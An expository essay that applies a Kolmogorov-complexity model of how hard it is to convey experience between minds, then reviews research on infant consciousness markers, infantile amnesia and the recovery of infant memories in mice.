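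*The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) attributes ineffability to a similar mismatch. Two machines can agree that a rectangle has four right angles even if they represent rectangles and right angles with different internal signals, because each has tied the shared words to its own signals. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the signals match. Ji and colleagues make the same point about artificial language systems, which give each word an arbitrary number and a long list of values representing its meaning. Someone who receives only the number learns nothing about the values. In both cases, a longer message wouldn't help if it only added shared words whose inner counterparts the listener lacked.

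A speaker can convey an experience with less information when the listener already knows something about the speaker's mind. For example, suppose a computer stores each colour as three 8-bit numbers, so that specifying one takes up to 24 bits. If Alice uses a palette of only eight colours, each equally often, and Bob has a copy of the palette, she can tell him which colour she means with 3 bits. Without the palette, Bob may need all 24.

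In the model, a "mind" is something like Alice's palette. It consists of the probabilities of all the states she might be in, which depend on the connections in her brain. Bob has a different brain, but it gives him a head start, because the two share an evolutionary history and perhaps a culture. When he receives a message *m*, the average number of bits he needs to recover her experience satisfies

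average cost ≤ *H*(*S*|*m*) + *K*(speaker's mind | listener's mind) + *c*.

Here *H*(*S*|*m*) is the uncertainty the message would leave someone who already knew Alice's mind, and *c* is a constant. In the worked example, a single word leaves 8 bits of uncertainty. If a 100-bit program could turn a description of Bob's mind into a description of Alice's, Bob would need at most 108 bits plus *c*. The extra information he needs, compared with someone who knew her mind, is therefore at most *K*(speaker's mind | listener's mind) plus a constant.

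This fits the common belief that people are best understood by others like them. *Now is the time*, a paper on methods for studying experience between people, adopts the model and adds that how well two people can synchronise may also affect what they can communicate.

Ji and colleagues consider the extreme case of a listener with no mind at all, who has only the message. They expect this listener to need a much longer description of an experience, but still a finite one, and they conclude that experiences can in principle be described to anyone. This follows from their initial assumption that an experience can be represented by a list of numbers with limited precision, since any such list has a finite description. Nagel could accept that assumption and still deny that someone who receives the list knows what the experience is like.

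### Why describing upward costs more

The following comparison of a simple mind with a complex one isn't in Ji and colleagues' paper, but deriving it takes only standard rules of Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a simple mind takes 1,000 bits to specify and a complex mind takes 1,000,000.

1. The complex listener can ignore its own mind and use the shortest program that specifies the simple one from nothing. So *K*(simple | complex) is at most about 1,000.
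2. One way to specify the complex mind is to specify the simple mind first and then supply whatever turns it into the complex one. This takes *K*(simple) + *K*(complex | simple) bits.
3. That route can't be shorter than the shortest route, which takes 1,000,000 bits. So *K*(complex | simple) is at least about 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 999,000.

"About" covers terms that are small beside these totals. The exact costs depend on how much information the two minds share, which can't be more than the 1,000 bits in the simple one:

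| Bits shared | Further bits the complex listener needs | Further bits the simple listener needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 999,500 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 999,000 |

The gap is 999,000 bits in every row, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on the larger mind containing the smaller one. Even in the top row, where the minds have nothing in common, the complex listener needs only 1,000 bits.

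Two minds can be strange to each other even when neither is more complex. If each takes 1,000,000 bits to specify and they share 600,000, each needs 400,000 more to specify the other. A human and a bat might be in roughly this position, each needing a large and similar amount of extra information.

### What the asymmetry leaves open

These figures are for whole minds, but a listener usually wants to recover one experience. The formula for two people gives only an upper bound on the number of bits needed for that, and the bound can be far too high. Describing Alice's whole palette takes up to 8 × 24 = 192 bits, so by the formula Bob needs at most 3 + 192 = 195 bits, plus a constant, to recover one colour. But the colour can always be specified directly in about 24 bits.

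The derivation sets an upper limit on the loss. For a complex listener the limit is low, which guarantees that little is lost. For a simple listener it is high, so the derivation doesn't predict how well that listener will understand any given thought. For example, a superintelligent system might think that 17 is a prime number, which a human would easily understand.

The minimum information a listener needs to specify one experience depends on how complex that experience is. If the experience takes 50,000 bits to specify and the listener's mind takes 1,000, the listener must get at least about 49,000 bits from elsewhere. A message of 6,125 characters, or about two pages, could supply them at 8 bits per character, the most that the 256-character alphabet allows. Ordinary English would need several times more characters because it is so predictable. Communication can therefore succeed even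 when the listener needs many more bits, provided that the message can be long and the listener can use it.

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure whether the listener can use a description. It counts the length of a program but not the time or memory needed to run it, and Ji and colleagues note that a program with a short description may need a long computation. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, but no computer could finish running it. A beginner's habits might take more bits to specify, which would make the perfect player the simpler of the two by this measure. So the asymmetry holds for minds that differ in the length of their shortest description, and a more capable mind needn't have the longer one. There is also no general method for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, so there are no figures for comparing a dog with its owner.

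Ji and colleagues seem to overlook this limit when they discuss how people infer each other's thoughts. They argue that if Bob's brain is good at turning Alice's message into an experience like hers, it takes fewer bits to specify her experience given his than given the message. But apart from random noise, Bob's experience is computed from the message and his brain, so anyone who had both could run the same computation with a short added instruction. Bob's skill saves work, which matters a great deal in conversation, but it doesn't save a significant number of bits. Their other argument is sounder, that if Alice knows something about Bob's mind, she can choose a message that leaves him less to work out.

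Their reading of Mary, Jackson's colour scientist, also relies on the difference between having a description and being able to use it. They say that memorising how a brain responds to red doesn't enable one's own brain to respond that way. On their account, Mary finds other people's experience of red ineffable partly because her brain works differently from theirs, and she acquires a new way of responding when she sees red. They consider this account closest to David Lewis's view.

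The distinction is plausible, but the formula doesn't capture it. *K*(speaker's mind | listener's mind) is the length of the shortest program that produces the speaker's mind from the listener's, by any method. If Mary has memorised a complete description of a brain that sees colour, a short program could copy that description out of her own brain. The formula would then place her close to the people whose experience she can't imagine. Ji and colleagues also mention a different measure, the distance between two brains' connection strengths, which could still place her far from them. Their account of Mary needs a measure like this, because it depends on what her brain can do rather than on what someone could extract from it.

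The same problem limits what the complex listener gains. An adult with a complete specification of a newborn's mind could use it to predict the newborn's responses and describe how its experience is organised. The adult might also be able to imagine the experience, but that would depend on whether an adult brain can still respond as a newborn's does. The model doesn't settle that, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave open some questions about the link between brain and experience.

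Even when a few bits of information would be enough to identify an experience, a listener may have no way of getting them. Newborns cannot speak, so an adult has to start with the whole range of states a newborn might be in and narrow it down using other evidence, such as crying, movement and recordings of brain activity.

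## Evidence about what infants experience

Infancy is a good test of whether a complex mind can easily understand a simpler one, because every adult was once a newborn. But infants can't report their experiences and adults don't remember them, so researchers have to infer from behaviour and brain activity whether infants experience anything and, if so, what it might be like.

Most specialists now think that newborns have experiences. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) polled 247 people at two conferences in 2025, one on infant consciousness and one on consciousness in general. Three-quarters said that newborns are typically conscious, 9% said they aren't, and the rest were undecided. Most thought newborns have sensory and emotional experiences (87% each), but only 24% thought they have cognitive ones. Neuroscientists were less likely than philosophers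 to think that newborns are conscious (66% versus 83%). The figures may not represent the field, since only about a fifth of the registered participants answered.

### When experience begins

People disagree about when consciousness begins partly because they disagree about what it requires. On the *late-onset view*, infants become conscious around their first birthday at the earliest. This view draws on higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. In an example from Scientific American's *When does consciousness emerge in babies?*, someone sees a red apple and thinks "I see a red apple", and this thought makes the seeing conscious. The argument about infants runs as follows:

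1. A mental state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state.
2. To do so, it needs a concept of the state, such as the concept of seeing.
3. Infants under one year old don't have concepts of this kind.
4. Infants under one year old therefore have no conscious states.

Feeling cold doesn't seem to require thinking that one is cold. Defenders of higher-order theories answer that a state can't feel like anything to a creature unless the creature is somehow aware of being in it. Even if they are right, that awareness may not require concepts. Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues (2023) note in *Consciousness in the cradle* that some newer versions of these theories require only that the brain track how reliable its perceptions are.

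One-year-olds seem to have some sense of how sure they are of a choice. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* reports an experiment in which 55 infants aged 12 months looked for a face that flashed on one side of a screen for 50 to 300 milliseconds. After a delay, the face came back on the same side as a reward for waiting. Infants who had looked to the correct side kept looking for longer than those who had chosen wrongly. The result does not show whether younger infants also have this sense.

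On the *early-onset view*, consciousness is probably present at birth or soon after, and perhaps in the last three months of pregnancy. Several of the theories that don't require concepts fit this view, but not all. The table draws on Bayne and colleagues and on *Infant Consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira, 2026), an encyclopedia article on the current state of the debate.

| Theory | What consciousness requires | When it would begin |
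|---|---|---|
| Higher-order (traditional form) | Thoughts about one's own mental states | After the first birthday |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback within sensory areas of the brain | About 7 months, at least for vision |
| Global workspace | Sharing information across the brain | Unclear, possibly at birth |
| Integrated information | A system that integrates information | At or before birth |
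| Midbrain theories | Activity in structures below the cortex | Before birth |

Many researchers think experience could begin at about 24 weeks of pregnancy at the earliest, when nerve fibres connect the cortex to the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. Passos-Ferreira reports that a minority consider the midbrain sufficient for experience and allow for an earlier start. Others put the start later. The paediatrician Hugo Lagercrantz emphasises birth, when a surge of noradrenaline wakes the brain. *When does consciousness arise?* objects that fetuses respond to stimulation well before birth, and gives the third trimester as the most likely starting point. But a fetus can respond without feeling anything, and Koch, in *What Do Babies Really Know?*, suggests that it may feel no more than an adult does in deep, dreamless sleep.

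Some of the theories don't make clear predictions either. Bayne and colleagues point out that supporters of global workspace theory haven't specified how widely a brain must share information for consciousness to arise. They propose setting the theories aside and looking directly for signs of consciousness.

### Signs used in place of speech

A *marker* of consciousness is a sign that, in adults, tends to accompany conscious experience. Newborns look at faces and grimace when something hurts, but both responses could be automatic. People with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex, say they can't see an object but can often point to it. Much research on infants therefore looks at the brain.

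When an adult glimpses a picture, the sensory areas of the brain respond within 200 to 300 milliseconds, whether or not the person reports seeing it. A later, more widespread response appears abruptly once the picture lasts long enough for the person to notice it. In *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants*, Kouider, Stahlhut and colleagues (2013) looked for the same abrupt response in 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months. The infants wore electrode caps and watched faces that appeared for different lengths of time among patterns that made them hard to see. In every age group, a late, slow wave increased abruptly at about the expected threshold for noticing the faces. The wave started at around 750 milliseconds in the older infants and 900 in the 5-month-olds, in whom it was also weaker.

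The abrupt jump is better evidence of conscious sight than the wave alone, because a response that only tracked how long the face was on screen should grow gradually. But the wave may reflect something else. *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants* reports a similar wave, which began at 700 milliseconds and peaked at around 1,000, and notes that researchers have also linked it to recognition memory.

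Another marker is the *attentional blink*, a lapse of attention. Adults watching for two pictures in a rapid stream often miss the second if it comes soon after the first, but only when they consciously see the first. *Acceleration of information processing en route to perceptual awareness in infancy* (Hochmann and Kouider, 2022) reports a blink at 5 and 8 months that became shorter with age. *Markers of consciousness in infants* (Frohlich and Bayne, 2024) reports that the same procedure produces a blink of 200 milliseconds in adults and 1,200 milliseconds in 5-month-olds.

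Leroy, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of the attentional blink in preverbal infants*, found the effect in 4-month-olds. They showed infants a teddy bear in the middle of a screen, followed by a face on one side. The infants missed the face if it came 400 milliseconds after the bear. At 800 milliseconds they noticed it only on the left, and at 1,200 milliseconds they noticed it on both sides.

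Lee, Tsurumi and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional blink in infants under 7 months*, found no blink at 5 or 6 months, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Researchers detect a blink when infants miss the second picture after a short gap but see it after a longer one. This experiment used gaps of 200 and 800 milliseconds, and the infants apparently couldn't take in both pictures at either gap, as one would expect if the blink lasts 1,200 milliseconds at this age. However, the pictures changed every 100 milliseconds, and infants under 180 days old couldn't identify even a single target at that speed, so the younger infants may have failed because the pictures went by too fast.

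Researchers can also test whether infants notice an unexpected sound. Suppose a baby repeatedly hears four identical tones followed by a different one. After enough repetitions, the baby should expect the change at the end. Five identical tones would then be surprising, but only to a listener who remembers the earlier sequences. Adults generally show a late brain response called the P300 to this kind of surprise only when they are conscious. Frohlich and Bayne cite studies that found similar responses in 3-month-olds and newborns.

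The neuroscientist Julia Moser and her colleagues repeated the test with 56 fetuses between 25 and 40 weeks of pregnancy, and found a response from 35 weeks onward. Moser told Scientific American that the work doesn't show that a fetus is conscious. Her former co-author Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz has doubts because the fetuses responded to an unexpected sequence but not to an odd tone within a sequence. They may have heard each sequence as a single sound and noticed only that one sound had replaced another.

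Brain scans also provide evidence from birth. In awake adults, a network that is active during mind-wandering tends to quieten when networks for directing attention become active, and vice versa. This alternation breaks down under anaesthesia. Hu, Cusack and Naci found both kinds of network, and signs of the same alternation, in nearly 300 full-term newborns and in 73 premature babies scanned around their due dates. Researchers usually scan infants while they sleep, so this is evidence that newborns have some of the brain organisation involved in consciousness, but not that they were conscious during the scan.

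### The argument from several markers

Frohlich and Bayne accept that researchers can't confidently apply any single adult marker to infants, so they rely on a cluster of markers, as Bayne and colleagues did in 2023. They argue that each marker rarely appears in unconscious adults, that markers of several kinds appear in the first months of life, and that consciousness would explain why they appear together. They conclude that infants are probably conscious by 5 months, if not earlier.

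Another proposed marker of awareness combines sight and hearing. An adult who hears "ba" while watching lips form "ga" tends to hear "da". This illusion disappears if the experimenter keeps the adult from consciously seeing the lips. Infants show the illusion reliably from 5 months.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the probability of consciousness depends on whether the markers are independent. Suppose that infants have a 50% chance of being conscious at 5 months, and that each of four markers is three times as likely to appear in a conscious infant as in an unconscious one. If the markers are independent, finding all four multiplies the odds of consciousness by 3<sup>4</sup>, to 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If all four appear because of a single change in the brain, they count as only one marker, and the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

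The real markers probably fall between these extremes. The late response to faces, the blink and the response to unexpected sounds are all closely tied to global workspace theory. Processing also speeds up generally during infancy, probably because a fatty insulation called myelin spreads along nerve fibres in the cortex. Faster processing might cause several markers to appear at about the same age without making an unconscious infant conscious.

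*Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness*, a published reply to Bayne and colleagues, welcomes their method but points out that other markers appear late. Professor Bremner, who co-wrote it, told Medical Xpress (2024) that some suggest an age of about one year and a few emerge only at 3 or 4 years. Frohlich and Bayne's partial answer is that a missing marker counts against consciousness only if conscious creatures reliably have it. Infants can't talk, but neither can many conscious adults with brain injuries. Toddlers don't usually recognise themselves in a mirror until about 18 months, but the mirror test measures self-consciousness, which may come later than sensation. Researchers still have to decide which late markers to discount, and that is hard without relying on a theory of consciousness, which the cluster method tries to avoid.

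The harder objection is that adult markers may not indicate the same thing in infants. Researchers trust a marker largely because it matches what adults report, and they can't check for that match in someone who doesn't speak. A brain wave that takes three times as long to appear in a 5-month-old as in an adult may be the adult process running slowly, or a different process. Markers based on reports are also primarily evidence of access consciousness, and are evidence of feeling only if the two occur together in infants.

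These objections weaken the argument but don't defeat it, because it would be odd for an infant that felt nothing to show so many of the features that usually accompany experience in adults. The case is stronger at 5 months than at birth, when it rests mainly on the responses to sound and the brain networks. It provides the least evidence about pain, which Frohlich and Bayne leave out of their cluster because nobody has a well-confirmed way to distinguish felt pain in young infants from the nervous system's unfelt response to injury. Doctors still have to decide on treatment by weighing possible suffering against the risks of the drugs.

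### Whether infant experience is simpler

If infants do have experiences, these may be full of sensations they can't tell apart, rather than adult experiences with most of the content taken out. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James wrote that a baby feels everything as "one great blooming, buzzing confusion". He reasoned that a mind can't separate impressions it has only ever had together, so signals that reach a newborn all at once from the eyes, ears, skin and gut merge into a single experience.

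In *The Philosophical Baby* (2009), the psychologist Alison Gopnik compares adult attention to a spotlight, which picks out one thing and leaves the rest in the dark, and infant attention to a lantern, which lights up everything around it. Infants are worse than adults at suppressing what is irrelevant to their goals, so they take in more of their surroundings, and Gopnik thinks they may in some ways be more conscious than adults. Like James, she thinks infants take in a lot at once, but she doesn't think the result is a blur.

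James's version is too strong, because newborns can tell their mother's voice from a stranger's, so they don't merge everything they hear. Passos-Ferreira describes a general shift among researchers towards seeing early experience as structured. But some of the structure develops later. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* reports how the brains of infants aged 3 to 15 months responded to pictures of faces, limbs, corridors, written characters and cars. Reliable responses to faces as a category appeared at 4 to 6 months, and responses to limbs and places at around 6 to 8 months.

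The evidence on Gopnik's view is mixed, and neither of the two studies described here tested infants. Plebanek and Sloutsky (2017) asked 4- and 5-year-olds and adults to watch one of two overlapping shapes. The adults were better at noticing changes in that shape, but the children were better at noticing changes in the other one. But *I can see clearly now* reports that children aged 7 to 14 were less likely than adults to notice an unexpected object outside the focus of their attention.

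Leroy and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with Gopnik's view of infant consciousness as a lantern that lights up everything. Their 4-month-olds attended to a teddy bear strongly enough to miss a face, and how deeply they attended to it predicted whether they would notice the face. According to Trinity College Dublin's account of the 2023 review, *New research sheds fresh light on mystery of infant consciousness*, infants are aware of fewer items at a time than adults, though they can easily process more varied information. Gopnik's view is therefore more plausible as a claim about the range of things infants respond to than about how much they experience at any moment.

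Infants also perceive more slowly than adults, though a slower mind can still make distinctions that a faster one doesn't. Their speed changes a lot within the first year. In *Acceleration of visual object categorization in the first year of life*, the brains of 4-month-olds responded to the categories of pictures shown four times a second about as well as the brains of 9-month-olds did at twelve times a second.

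### Distinctions that adults miss

In *Is Face Processing Species-Specific During the First Year of Life?* (2002), Olivier Pascalis, Michelle de Haan and Charles Nelson showed 6-month-olds, 9-month-olds and adults a photograph of a face, then the same face beside a new one. Viewers tend to look longer at something new, so a longer look at the new face is evidence that they can tell the two apart. All three groups looked longer at the new face when the faces were human, but only the 6-month-olds did when the faces were monkey faces.

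Experience seems to cause the change. In 2005, Pascalis and colleagues reported that infants who regularly looked at pictures of monkeys between 6 and 9 months could still tell new monkeys apart at 9 months. Most infants see only human faces and come to specialize in them. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* describes a related change in the brain. By 12 months, one brain response to human faces peaks sooner when the face is upright, which suggests that infants increasingly process upright faces as wholes.

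Young infants can also notice changes in lighting that adults overlook. A white shirt looks white to an adult in both sunshine and shade, even though much less light reaches the eye in shade, because the adult visual system largely discounts the lighting. In *Pre-constancy Vision in Infants* (2015), Jiale Yang and colleagues tested whether young infants do the same. When changes in lighting made images differ slightly, in ways adults barely notice, 3- and 4-month-olds noticed the differences, but infants over 5 months no longer did. By 7 or 8 months, infants could tell a glossy surface from a matte one, a difference that is obvious to adults but that the youngest infants had missed.

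The interpretation of a related finding depends on one's theory of consciousness. If a picture flashes up and a pattern quickly follows it, adults often don't see the picture. According to Bayne and colleagues, this kind of masking doesn't work on infants under 7 months. They may see pictures that are invisible to older people. But according to recurrent processing theory, masking fails because young infants lack the feedback that it disrupts, and without this feedback they don't consciously see anything. The finding is also somewhat at odds with the 2013 experiment on faces, which used masks to find a visibility threshold in 5-month-olds.

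Infants appear to be able to tell apart some things that adults cannot, including the monkey faces and the changes in lighting. To imagine what a 4-month-old sees, an adult would therefore have to put back differences that adult vision discounts, as well as take away language, plans and knowledge.

These exceptions are limited, however. Looking longer at a new face shows that an infant has detected a difference, but not that the difference feels like anything. The adults' failure to look longer doesn't show that they couldn't learn to tell the monkeys apart, as zookeepers do. Adults who don't notice a change in lighting can still measure it with a camera and describe exactly how the two images differ.

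## What remains of infant memories

Almost no adults can remember infancy, so few can compare what researchers infer about it with their own past. Freud named this inability to remember *infantile amnesia*. It is puzzling because people learn so much in the same years, including how to walk and talk, and keep what they learned.

Most people date their earliest memory of a specific event to about age 3 or 4. In a review of more than 11,000 early memories, published in 2000, David Rubin found almost none from before age 3 (cited in Akhtar, Justice and colleagues, *Fictional First Memories*, 2018). Some people give an earlier date, often for a major event such as the birth of a sibling, but psychologists dispute whether those memories are genuine. The age also depends on what counts as a memory. Another study from 2000 put the first full memories at age 5 or 6 and treated earlier ones as fragments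 that don't feel like remembering.

There are three main explanations for infantile amnesia. Infants may never form memories of single events, they may form them and then lose them as the brain develops, or the memories may persist in a form that adults can't normally retrieve. Adults can't tell by introspection which is right, because they would recall nothing in any of these cases. An adult could remember what infancy was like only if the memories persist, because no reminder or medical technique can bring back memories that don't exist.

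### Whether infants form memories

Infants remember some things. *The ubiquity of episodic-like memory during infancy* (Behm, Turk-Browne and Kibbe, 2025) describes how the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier studied this with a mobile hung above the baby. The researcher first counts how often the baby kicks, then ties a ribbon from the baby's ankle to the mobile, so that kicking makes it move. Babies soon kick more. After a delay, the researcher hangs up the mobile again without connecting the ribbon. A baby who still kicks more than in the first count has remembered something.

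At 3 and 6 months, babies learned to move a mobile by kicking. Up to 72 hours later, they kicked more at that mobile than at a new one. Changing parts of the mobile or the surroundings removed the effect, so the babies had also retained details of the training. But they had trained for 12 to 30 minutes, often over several days, and the extra kicking tended to fade once it no longer moved the mobile, as conditioned habits do. A baby could develop a habit of kicking at a certain mobile in a certain room without remembering any particular occasion, just as a person can know how to swim without remembering any of the lessons.

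Deferred imitation is harder to explain as a habit. An experimenter shows an infant how to do something with an object, and a day later gives the infant the object to see whether they copy the action. After a demonstration of 20 to 30 seconds, infants of 12, 18 and 24 months copied the action, but 6-month-olds didn't. Adults with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure essential for remembering events, behave in such tests as if they had never seen the action. This suggests that infants who pass are using the same kind of memory that those adults have lost. However, some versions of the test repeat the demonstration many times or let infants practise, and infants may pass those through slow learning instead.

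Behm and colleagues call a memory *episodic-like* if it links arbitrary details, such as what happened and where, after one or a few brief exposures. They argue that many experiments on other topics also require this kind of memory. In one, 11-month-olds saw a toy seem to pass through a solid wall or float in the air. About half a minute later, in a different setting, they tended to choose that toy over a new one. They banged it if it had seemed to pass through the wall and dropped it if it had seemed to float, so they had remembered which event they had seen.

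### Scanning infants as they learn

Behavioural experiments don't show whether an infant's hippocampus is storing the memory. Yates, Turk-Browne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants* by scanning the brains of awake infants. The 26 infants, aged from about 4 to 25 months, saw unfamiliar pictures of faces, objects and scenes. An average of a minute later, the researchers showed each picture again beside a new one of the same kind and measured how long the infant looked at each. Tristan Yates describes the method in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Episodic-like memory in infancy*.

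The researchers then returned to the scans from the first time each picture appeared. The hippocampus, especially its rear part, had been more active for pictures that infants later looked at for longer than the new ones. This difference was larger in infants with a stronger average preference for the old pictures.

In the experiment with monkey faces, looking longer at the *new* face counted as evidence of memory. A preference in either direction shows that an infant can tell old from new, but researchers have traditionally associated a preference for the old with incomplete learning. Yates acknowledges this and adds that the test covered memory for single pictures, not for how the parts of an event fit together.

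The link between hippocampal activity and later looking was reliable only in infants over one year old. ScienceAlert's *Brain Scans Confirm Babies Form Memories, Challenging Long-Held Beliefs* reports that 11 of the 13 older infants showed it. If each infant had a 50% chance of showing it by luck, at least 11 of 13 would do so only about 1% of the time. This is good evidence of an effect, but 13 infants are too few to say exactly at what age it begins. Younger infants' visual responses were just as reliable as older infants', so poor scans probably don't explain why the younger group showed no reliable link.

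These results make it unlikely that infantile amnesia after the first birthday arises only because infants can't form memories of single events. If someone's first memory is from age 3, about two years of forgetting remain unexplained. Yates and colleagues conclude that the main cause may be what happens to memories after they form. Their test measured memory over about a minute, so this conclusion also depends on other evidence that infants' memories last longer, such as one-year-olds copying an action a day after seeing it.

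The first year is less clear. The same group had earlier found that the hippocampus was already involved in learning regularities at 3 months, well before the age at which they could detect it storing individual pictures. Yates suggests that a baby who knows very little may benefit from learning what usually happens before storing what happened once, though she calls this idea mostly theoretical. If she is right, much of what people keep from their first year may be general knowledge, with few or no memories of particular events for an adult to recover.

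### Forgetting in young rodents

Psychologists have often attributed infantile amnesia to young children's lack of abilities such as language or a sense of self. That lack may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because young mice forget quickly too. Researchers can also do experiments on rodents that they couldn't do on children.

In *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Regulates Forgetting During Adulthood and Infancy*, Akers and colleagues (2014) gave mice mild foot shocks in an unfamiliar chamber. A mouse that remembers the shocks freezes when it returns there. Adult mice still froze after four weeks. Mice shocked at 17 days old froze the next day, but much less after a week.

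The researchers suspected that new neurons were responsible. The hippocampus goes on producing neurons after birth, fastest in infancy, and these form connections that compete with older ones and may replace them. If this causes forgetting, extra new neurons should make adults forget, and fewer should help the young remember. Both predictions held:

- Adult mice that had a running wheel after training produced more new neurons and froze less six weeks later. Running before training had no such effect, so it hadn't simply made the mice less fearful. It also caused no forgetting in mice whose production of new neurons the researchers had limited.
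- Young mice with fewer new neurons froze more than normal young mice a week after training, though the two groups had done equally well after a day.

Guinea pigs and degus (a South American rodent) provide a further test, because they produce most of these neurons before birth. Four weeks after learning something, their young still remembered it. When the researchers gave the young animals a drug that increases the number of new neurons, the animals forgot.

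This is strong evidence that new neurons cause some of the forgetting in young rodents, but it doesn't show whether the memories are gone. New connections could destroy an old memory or just make it harder to retrieve.

In *Recovery of "Lost" Infant Memories in Mice*, Guskjolen, Kenney and colleagues (2018) investigated what remains of infant memories. They used mice bred so that any neuron active in the hours after a drug dose would permanently make a light-sensitive protein. They gave 17-day-old mice the drug, trained them with shocks in a chamber, and returned them to it 15, 30 or 90 days later. The mice barely froze until the researchers shone light on the marked neurons in one part of the hippocampus, and they stopped freezing when the light went off.

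Light didn't cause freezing in mice that hadn't received the drug, or in mice whose marked neurons had been active in their home cage or in a different, harmless chamber. The freezing therefore depended on the neurons that had been active during the shocks, and some trace of that experience must have survived for three months.

The memory came back only in part. Mice trained in infancy froze for 14% to 24% of the time under the light, compared with 61% to 72% for mice trained as adults and tested without the light. *Episodic memory development*, a review, calls the recovered recall "intact", which is too strong for these figures. Guskjolen and colleagues suggest that recall may have been partial because the light makes the marked neurons fire all at once, unlike a natural reminder. The young brain may also have stored the memory less thoroughly in the cortex, or some of the original connections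 may have disappeared. They conclude that young mice forget both because some of what they stored is lost and because retrieval fails.

The same review reports that in later experiments Power and colleagues recovered infant memories of objects and of an escape route in a maze, so the effect isn't limited to fear. *Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting* reports that early adversity, or activation of the mother's immune system during pregnancy, makes infantile amnesia end sooner.

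In Scientific American's *We Make Memories as Babies—So Why Do We Forget Them?* (2025), Turk-Browne calls experiments of this kind the best evidence that early memories persist, and says that researchers can't do the same in humans. But three months in a mouse is much shorter than the decades a memory would have to last in a person. The rodent work makes it reasonable to think that adults have some inaccessible traces of infancy, but it doesn't show that these traces are numerous or detailed.

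### First memories that may be fictional

Some adults say they remember infancy. Working with a BBC radio series on memory, Akhtar and colleagues surveyed listeners, asking them to describe their earliest memory and give their age at the time. They asked for one event that listeners were certain they remembered, excluding anything based on a photograph or a family story. After removing unusable answers, they had 6,441 memories.

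| Age given for the memory | Number | Share | Most common theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or younger | 2,487 | 38.6% | Prams (52%) |
| Between 2 and 5 | 3,371 | 52.3% | Toys (20%) |
| 6 or older | 583 | 9.1% | Home (59%) |

Of the memories in the top row, 893 (13.9% of the whole sample) dated to the age of 1 or younger. The version of the *Fictional First Memories* abstract on the Association for Psychological Science's website gives slightly lower totals but almost the same shares.

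Akhtar and colleagues argue that memories from age 2 or younger are largely fictional. They suggest that people combine a fragment of early experience, such as an image of a pram, with photographs, family stories and general knowledge of what babies do, and that the result comes to feel like a memory. They prefer the word "fictional" to "false" because such memories may play a useful part in a person's life story.

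The paper rejects the possibility that people had simply misdated memories from later childhood, because the early memories were about different things, such as prams and cots instead of toys and school. But this difference doesn't rule out misdating, because a person who remembers lying in a pram will naturally date the memory to infancy, whether it is real, invented or from a pram ride at the age of 3.

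The figure of nearly 40% probably overstates the share of implausible memories. Some people who said they were 2 may have been almost 3, which is close to the age at which many first memories begin. The 14% who gave an age of 1 or younger are a better measure. The respondents had also chosen to take part after hearing a programme about memory, so they may not be typical.

A more basic problem is that nobody checked the memories against records from the time. Akhtar and colleagues call them fictional mainly because earlier research suggested that children so young can't form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Patricia Bauer and four colleagues disputed that label in *Evidence Against Depiction as Fiction* (2019). Two of those colleagues, Qi Wang and Carole Peterson, had already found that children tend to date their first memories too late. If adults do the same, some genuine memories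 may be from an earlier age than people think.

Even so, some of the descriptions can't be simple records of an infant's experience. One person remembered "the first word I spoke". A baby who says a word doesn't know that it will count as the first, so at least that part of the memory must come from later. People were also more likely to see the earliest memories from the outside, as one would expect if the image had been built from a photograph. Respondents over 25 reported first memories from an average age of 3.16, compared with 3.56 for younger respondents, even though the older group had had more time to forget.

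Respondents rated memories from every age as moderately vivid, so vividness didn't help distinguish likely memories from unlikely ones. A vivid memory of infancy may still be something the adult mind put together.

### A stored trace and a relived past

The psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the term *episodic memory* in 1972, came to define it partly by how remembering feels. Someone with an episodic memory of a birthday party is aware of it as part of their own past and seems to relive some of it. A person who knows about the party only from a photograph may know all the same facts but lack that awareness.

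Neither the infant nor the mouse experiments test for this awareness. Yates notes that traditional definitions of episodic memory require conscious access, which nobody can assess in an infant who doesn't talk. Behm and colleagues use the term "episodic-like" for much the same reason. Their definition covers how quickly a memory forms and what it links together, but not whether the infant relives anything.

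A stored trace can affect behaviour without bringing back the experience that left it. A woman who spent weeks in hospital as a baby might feel uneasy whenever she smells disinfectant and have no idea why. She would have kept a trace of a state she was once in, but she wouldn't remember it in Tulving's sense. The same may be true of the mice that freeze under the light. The light may trigger only fear, without any impression of their earlier visit to the chamber.

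### Reactivating an infant trace in an adult brain

Suppose a future technique could safely do for a person what Guskjolen and colleagues did for mice, and the person felt something when it was used. The person might be back in the infant's state, or in an adult state caused by a memory trace from infancy.

Some evidence suggests that the original experience can partly return. In the mice, shining light on one part of the hippocampus also reactivated marked neurons in other parts of it and, at the longer delays, in some areas of the cortex. The light therefore restored some of the wider pattern of activity from the original shocks. If how an experience feels depends on the pattern of brain activity, restoring more of the pattern should bring the feeling closer to the original.

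But the pattern has to unfold in a brain that has changed. In Ji and colleagues' model, an experience is the path that brain activity follows, which depends on both where the activity starts and how the brain is connected. The same starting activity can therefore lead to a different experience if the connections have changed. Three months of new neurons have altered the region of a mouse's brain that the light stimulates. For a person, almost everything that gives an event its meaning has changed since infancy. Yates told Scientific American that even going from crawling to walking "changes your whole view of the world."

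Guskjolen and colleagues think that the recovered trace is "qualitatively different" from the one an adult mouse would have formed, and probably poorer. Comparing infant and adult memories of the same kind of event doesn't show how close the reactivated state was to what the young mouse originally went through, and freezing is too crude a measure to show it either.

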